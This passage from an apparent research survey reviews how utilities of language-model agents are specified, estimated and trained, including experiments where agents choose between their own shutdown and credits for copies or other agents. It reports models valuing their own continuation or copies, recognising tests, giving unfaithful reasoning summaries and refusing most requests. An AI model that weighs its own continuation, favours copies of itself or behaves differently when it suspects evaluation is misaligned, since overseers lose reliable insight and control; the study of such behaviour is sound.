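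Su and colleagues see three advantages in stating the objective in language. A sentence keeps more of what the designer means than a weighted sum does, and the same sentence can apply to 2 robots or 20. A language model can compare the robots' behaviour with the instruction and revise their rewards when something goes wrong. People who can't read code can also check the objective.

They describe two ways to use such instructions. In the first, a language model turns the instruction into a reward program, and the agents train on that. The agents still have a written numerical reward, as in the Overcooked experiments described earlier, but a language model writes it. In the second, language models control the agents directly and coordinate by talking to each other, without a reward function for the task.

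The evidence comes mostly from single agents. In the EUREKA project, GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks, and its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Another system, CARD, uses a language model instead of a person to judge whether the resulting behaviour matches the objective. Su and colleagues also point to DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason step by step when its developers rewarded it for answers they could verify. DeepSeek-R1 is weaker support for their thesis, because checking a proof or a program yields a numerical reward, and there is no comparable check for "work together smoothly".

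They acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited, and propose five experiments but don't run them. The first would compare rewards written by language models with expert-designed ones on hard coordination tasks. Urgun's GARDEN experiments, discussed earlier, came close to this test, with favourable results, but GARDEN had a task score to show which programs worked, and an instruction doesn't supply one.

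Su and colleagues also concede several practical problems. A call to GPT-4 takes 1 to 10 seconds, which is too slow to do at every step of training. A language model may write a reward that looks sensible but encourages something dangerous. Demonstrations typically involve 2 to 10 agents, and it is unclear how well the approach would work with hundreds. No standard tests exist for whether a group's behaviour matches a description.

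The main weakness of stating objectives in language is ambiguity. An instruction to cooperate could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. Different models may interpret it differently, and so may one model under different prompts. Two negotiating agents given the same instruction to reach a good deal for everyone could therefore clash over what counts as fair, like the separately trained agents in the first section.

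Some agents ask a language model how much a person would pay for various options, given what the person has said, and then estimate a utility function from the answers. This turns the person's words into numbers but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using six models and examples about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large, persistent inconsistencies, so no single utility function could reproduce a model's answers. Conitzer raised the same problem about people's own comparisons, and having a language model answer for them doesn't avoid it.

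### Estimating a utility from choices

If nobody wrote an agent's utility, researchers can try to infer it from what the agent does. The difficulty is that a choice may reflect a mistake as well as a preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October, therefore estimate both at once. They assume that an agent's utility is

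U = (m · [(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + e·E) / 10

where X is the agent's own money, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental outcome. The weight m is for money and e is for the environment, while a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. A positive q means that the agent dislikes inequality, and a negative q means that it likes it. The weights satisfy m + |q| + e = 1. For an agent that cares only about money, this is the weighted sum used earlier for social preferences, with λ = a/(1 − a).

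The second part of the model describes how the agent acts on this utility. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value), so an agent with a high β nearly always takes the action it values most. Four other parameters let the agent discount later rounds, look only one round ahead on some decisions, favour or avoid its previous action, and occasionally choose at random.

The two parts have to be estimated together because different combinations can produce the same behavior. Suppose, for example, that an agent cares only about how much money it and its partner earn, and must contribute either all 10 of its tokens to a common project or none. Each token returns 0.4 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner. Contributing everything lowers the agent's earnings by 6 and raises its partner's by 8, which changes U by 1.4a − 0.6. If the agent contributes 73% of the time, it might have an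 a of 0.5 and a β of 10, or it might be more altruistic and more erratic, with an a of 0.6 and a β of about 4.2. Changing the payoffs can separate these explanations. If each token returns only 0.65 to the partner, the first agent should contribute 56% of the time and the second 65%.

Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs in this way across 500 scenarios for each of three games:

- In the Public Goods Game, contributing costs the contributor money but raises the players' total earnings.
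- In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, both players may lose part of their remaining money if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, both players draw on a stock that regrows but can collapse.

Each game lasted one to five rounds. The prompt stated the fixed rule that the partner followed, so the agent didn't have to guess what the partner would do. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers also gave them 15 sets of simpler choices of the kind economists and psychologists use to measure preferences, such as dividing money with another person or giving up money to retire emission permits.

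Without any instructions about what to value, the models looked much more generous in the simple choices than in the games. In the simple choices, all three valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in every game their weight on it, a, was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, while q was near zero in both settings. The models earned more for themselves in the final rounds than their simple choices predicted. Since nothing came after those rounds, poor planning can't fully explain the difference.

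*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also found a gap between stated preferences and behaviour. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. Yet the paper reports that even such consistent preferences failed to work as incentives.

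Abels and colleagues then used 24 descriptions with different priorities to tell the models what to value. The estimates broadly followed the instructions. In the games, the average a was 0.05 for models told to care only about their own money and 0.93 for those told to care only about their partner's. But the estimates often failed to reflect finer differences. Intended money weights of one third and one half produced estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. For agents told to care only about the environment, e was 0.99 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma, 0.88 in the Public Goods Game and 0.42 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma.

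The estimates still carried over to some extent. The researchers fitted the model to one game and used it, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. Its most likely action was usually right at least as often as the prediction of a perfect planner with the intended weights. Estimates from the Collective-Risk Dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others. But the researchers transferred the estimates of mistakes along with those of preferences, so the predictions don't show that the preferences alone were stable.

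The utility also contains only the motives that the researchers put into it. Abels and colleagues tested only one wording of each game and each instruction. They note that their method does not guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from mistakes. If the partners could learn, they would also have to estimate the agent's beliefs, because an agent that wrongly expects its partner to retaliate could look altruistic.

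### Why cooperation does not show concern for others

In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, an agent can protect its partner's money by protecting its own, so its behavior may not show whether it cares about its partner. The same ambiguity arose outside the laboratory when agents built on OpenAI models took part in a security incident involving the platform Hugging Face. Some appeared to give up part of their own chance of success to help the group. They may have valued the group's success for its own sake, expected help in return, or wanted something that the others were also likely to bring about.

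*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) uses a causal diagram to separate such explanations. In the diagram, an agent's action depends on a utility made up of concern for itself and concern for others. Its concern for itself comes from an action's direct benefits and its instrumental benefits, such as a favour that the other agent will return. The agent's beliefs about the other agent affect both the other's instrumental value and how much the agent cares about it. An agent that gives up credits to help another could therefore be acting out of either concern, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

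The researchers propose four experiments, each of which changes something that ought to affect only some of these paths:

| What the researcher changes | Informative result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for cooperation, such as whether others will learn of the choice | Cooperation changes | Instrumental motives |
| The reward, from credits to something with little further use | The agent still helps | Concern for the other agent |
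| A description that shouldn't affect the other agent's usefulness | Cooperation changes | Concern for the other agent |
| A description that should affect its usefulness | Cooperation stays the same | Absence of instrumental motives |

The opposite results in the last two rows would do little to identify the agent's motive. If a description changes an agent's usefulness and cooperation changes too, either motive could be responsible. Each experiment also depends on the researcher being right about what the change affects, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several experiments.

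The researchers tried this in a simulation where agents earn credits by doing tasks and pay 10 credits per round to keep running. An agent whose balance falls below zero is shut down. In one prompt, an agent with 9 credits chooses between a package that pays it 1 credit and the other agent nothing, and a package that pays it nothing and the other agent 100. After the round's fee, the first package leaves it with exactly zero credits, while the second gets it shut down. In some experiments, the researchers replaced credits with the models' favourite kinds of task as rewards, because these have less instrumental value.

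The researchers varied the description of the other agent, which could be a copy with the same memory or a model with different weights. Some prompts called the copy a "continuation" and others called it a "fork", but the descriptions were otherwise identical. The researchers also compared a baseline, in which the other agent would not learn of the choice, with a setting in which future partners would see it.

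GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as much as credits for itself, and it valued credits for most other agents less. It often accepted being shut down if a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would get them. When its choices were public, it gave others more credits and more of their favourite tasks. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it cared about agents it regarded as very close to itself and cooperated with others mainly for instrumental reasons. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, though it put some value on keeping any other agent running.

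Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other agent's credits as much as its own and often accepted being shut down to keep another agent running. Making its choices public changed little, which suggests that it wasn't trying to build a reputation. It was less protective of an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. One of the public results is based on very few answers, because Fable refused 43 of 48 requests.

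In a third setting, each model was told that it was in an evaluation that would run many times and measure its average credits. Fable favoured copies of itself, as one might expect from an agent coordinating with partners whose choices it can predict. The other two models mostly kept more credits for themselves.

The conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how we interpret "continuation". If the model took this to mean its own future, giving credits to the continuation was a way of saving them for itself, and accepting a shutdown made sense because something it regarded as itself would go on. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that AI agents may not draw a sharp line between themselves and others. Without that line, payoffs can't be clearly divided into "own" and "other", which every social preference in the earlier sections requires.

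Reading the models' reasoning only partly helped to explain their choices. GLM 5.3's reasoning, which was fully visible, usually mentioned reputation when its choices changed in the public setting. But it didn't clearly explain why the model gave its favourite tasks to the video-game player at a noticeably different rate. The reasoning summaries available for GPT-5.6 Sol almost entirely missed several changes in its behaviour. GLM 5.3 also referred to the situation as a test or simulation in 19% of its baseline answers. Perrault and Wilder expect small changes in framing to alter the behaviour of current models, and present the results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

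### Training a model on an explicit utility

A designer can also choose a utility, rather than infer one, and train a model on the choices it implies. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-4o. Before this training, the model cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 30% for people, and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Prompting it to be selfish or moral didn't fix this.

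The researchers used two utilities. The selfish agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent follows Alger and Weibull's formula from earlier, with a degree of morality κ of 1/2. For each agent, the researchers generated 400 examples of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs. Each example contained the best choice and the calculation that led to it. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and estimated what the new agents' choices in three games implied about their utilities:

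| Parameter | Original model | Selfish agent (target) | Moral agent (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| κ | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |

The training moved most of the parameters towards their targets but left both agents averse to being ahead. The selfish agent correctly defected whenever it moved second, but it also cooperated whenever it moved first, which was a clear mistake. In one version of the game, its stated beliefs implied an expected payoff of 27.5 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many examples in which a selfish first mover should cooperate.

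They then tested the agents in situations unlike the training games. In one, a self-driving car must either sacrifice its passengers or hit 20 pedestrians. The agent imagined itself in the car with a family member or a coworker and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it would be to buy a car that saves the most lives. The moral agent gave similar ratings, about 66 and 67. The selfish agent gave 20 with a family member in the car and 87.5 with a coworker, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a sign of self-interest. But the agent itself is in the car both times, so a purely selfish agent should want a car that protects its passengers, and the selfish agent rated its likelihood of buying one at only 0 and about 1.

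The other test was a pricing game between two firms that sell similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and a firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells

100 · e^(8−4p) / (e^(8−4p) + e^(8−4p′) + 1)

units. The equilibrium price in a single round is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. Pairs of identical agents played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The average prices in the last 20 rounds were:

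| Agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues regard the moral agents' low prices as consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could choose. However, the utility they trained on implies something else if the agents' payoffs are their profits. When both firms ask what would happen if the other charged the same price, each has a reason to charge more. In a single round, the price that two such agents would settle on satisfies

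4(p − 1) · (1 − (1 + κ)s) = 1

where s is the share of potential customers that each firm serves. This gives 1.47 when κ is 0, 1.93 when κ is 1 and about 1.71 when κ is 1/2. The moral agents should therefore have charged more than the selfish ones, but under both prompts they charged less. Low prices would fit the moral rule better if it also covered customers, who had no payoff in the training games.

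The fine-tuning clearly changed the agents' behaviour in new settings, left their factual accuracy about the same, and improved their results on several safety tests. But the pricing game suggests that the agents learned something looser than the formula, such as a general idea of fair conduct. A designer who relied on the formula to predict prices would have got the direction of the difference wrong.

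### When wording changes the choice

All these estimates assume that an agent's utility depends only on outcomes. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews evidence that this is often false of people. Players of a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate at different rates depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In another experiment, people chose between an equal division of money and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the unequal option when it was called "more generous", and more chose the equal option when it was called "more fair". The amounts were the same each time, so no utility function based on the amounts alone can explain the difference, even if it gives weight to other people's payoffs.

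People with such preferences may still have a utility function, but it has to apply to descriptions. In the language-based games that Capraro and colleagues discuss, the modeller chooses a language, which is a set of sentences that can be true or false. A situation is a complete and consistent description in that language, and each player's utility function assigns a number to every situation. An ordinary game is the special case in which the sentences describe only what each player does.

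A richer language can change the analysis considerably. Suppose two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives them 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs alone, both would defect. Now suppose each player also hates to confirm the other's low opinion of it, and loses 6 if it defects when the other expected it to. If B expects A to defect, A does better by cooperating. If B doesn't expect it, A does better by defecting. So whichever action A settles on, it would rather switch once B correctly expects that action.

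*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes measuring such effects by adding the emotional tone of an action's description to the money the action brings. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) reports that GPT-4's ratings of tone helped explain how much people gave away in an experiment, beyond what the economic consequences of their choices explained. This evidence is about people, but language models learned from what people wrote, so one might expect them to respond to similar cues.

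Some evidence suggests that the framing of a prompt affects how language models choose. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more often when a prompt describes a game as sharing between friends than when it describes the same payoffs as business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses cooperation rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new experiments. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes research in which models responded to defaults and suggestions, sometimes much more strongly than people do.

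A stricter test multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, which leaves the preferences and the equilibria unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in five languages, with scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language. The comparison between languages is imperfect because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

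An agent whose choices change when the penalties are scaled may still have a stable utility. Suppose an agent wants to avoid penalties but also puts a fixed value of 1 on acting cooperatively. In a single round of the original game, cooperating adds 2 or 4 to its penalty, depending on what the other player does, so it defects. If all the penalties are a tenth as large, cooperating adds only 0.2 or 0.4, so it cooperates. Its utility hasn't changed, but it includes a value for cooperating that the payoff table leaves out. But this explanation doesn't fit the finding that, when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative.

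Other experiments found less sensitivity to scale. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying all the payoffs made no qualitative difference, but the models started cooperating at lower levels of similarity when cooperation brought the other player a larger benefit at the same cost. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models likewise contributed more to a common project as its returns rose, in both English and Vietnamese, though their contributions often fell faster in the early rounds in Vietnamese.

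Models therefore respond to both payoffs and wording, and the balance between them varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that the prompt, the subject, the model and even its version affect the results of tests that check whether a model's choices are consistent enough to come from a utility function. A utility estimated under one wording can still help predict choices under that wording, as the transfers between games in Abels and colleagues' study suggest. Nobody has shown that the same weights would hold if those games were described differently.

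This matters for methods that modify a game and expect agents to play the new version like the old one. Two games that differ only in the scale of their payoffs are isomorphic, and the main arguments for safe Pareto improvements assume that agents play isomorphic games alike, but the models that Han and colleagues tested often played them differently. A designer could avoid relying on this assumption by showing the model the situation in its original words and translating its answer, much as the scaffolding for surrogate goals does with threats.
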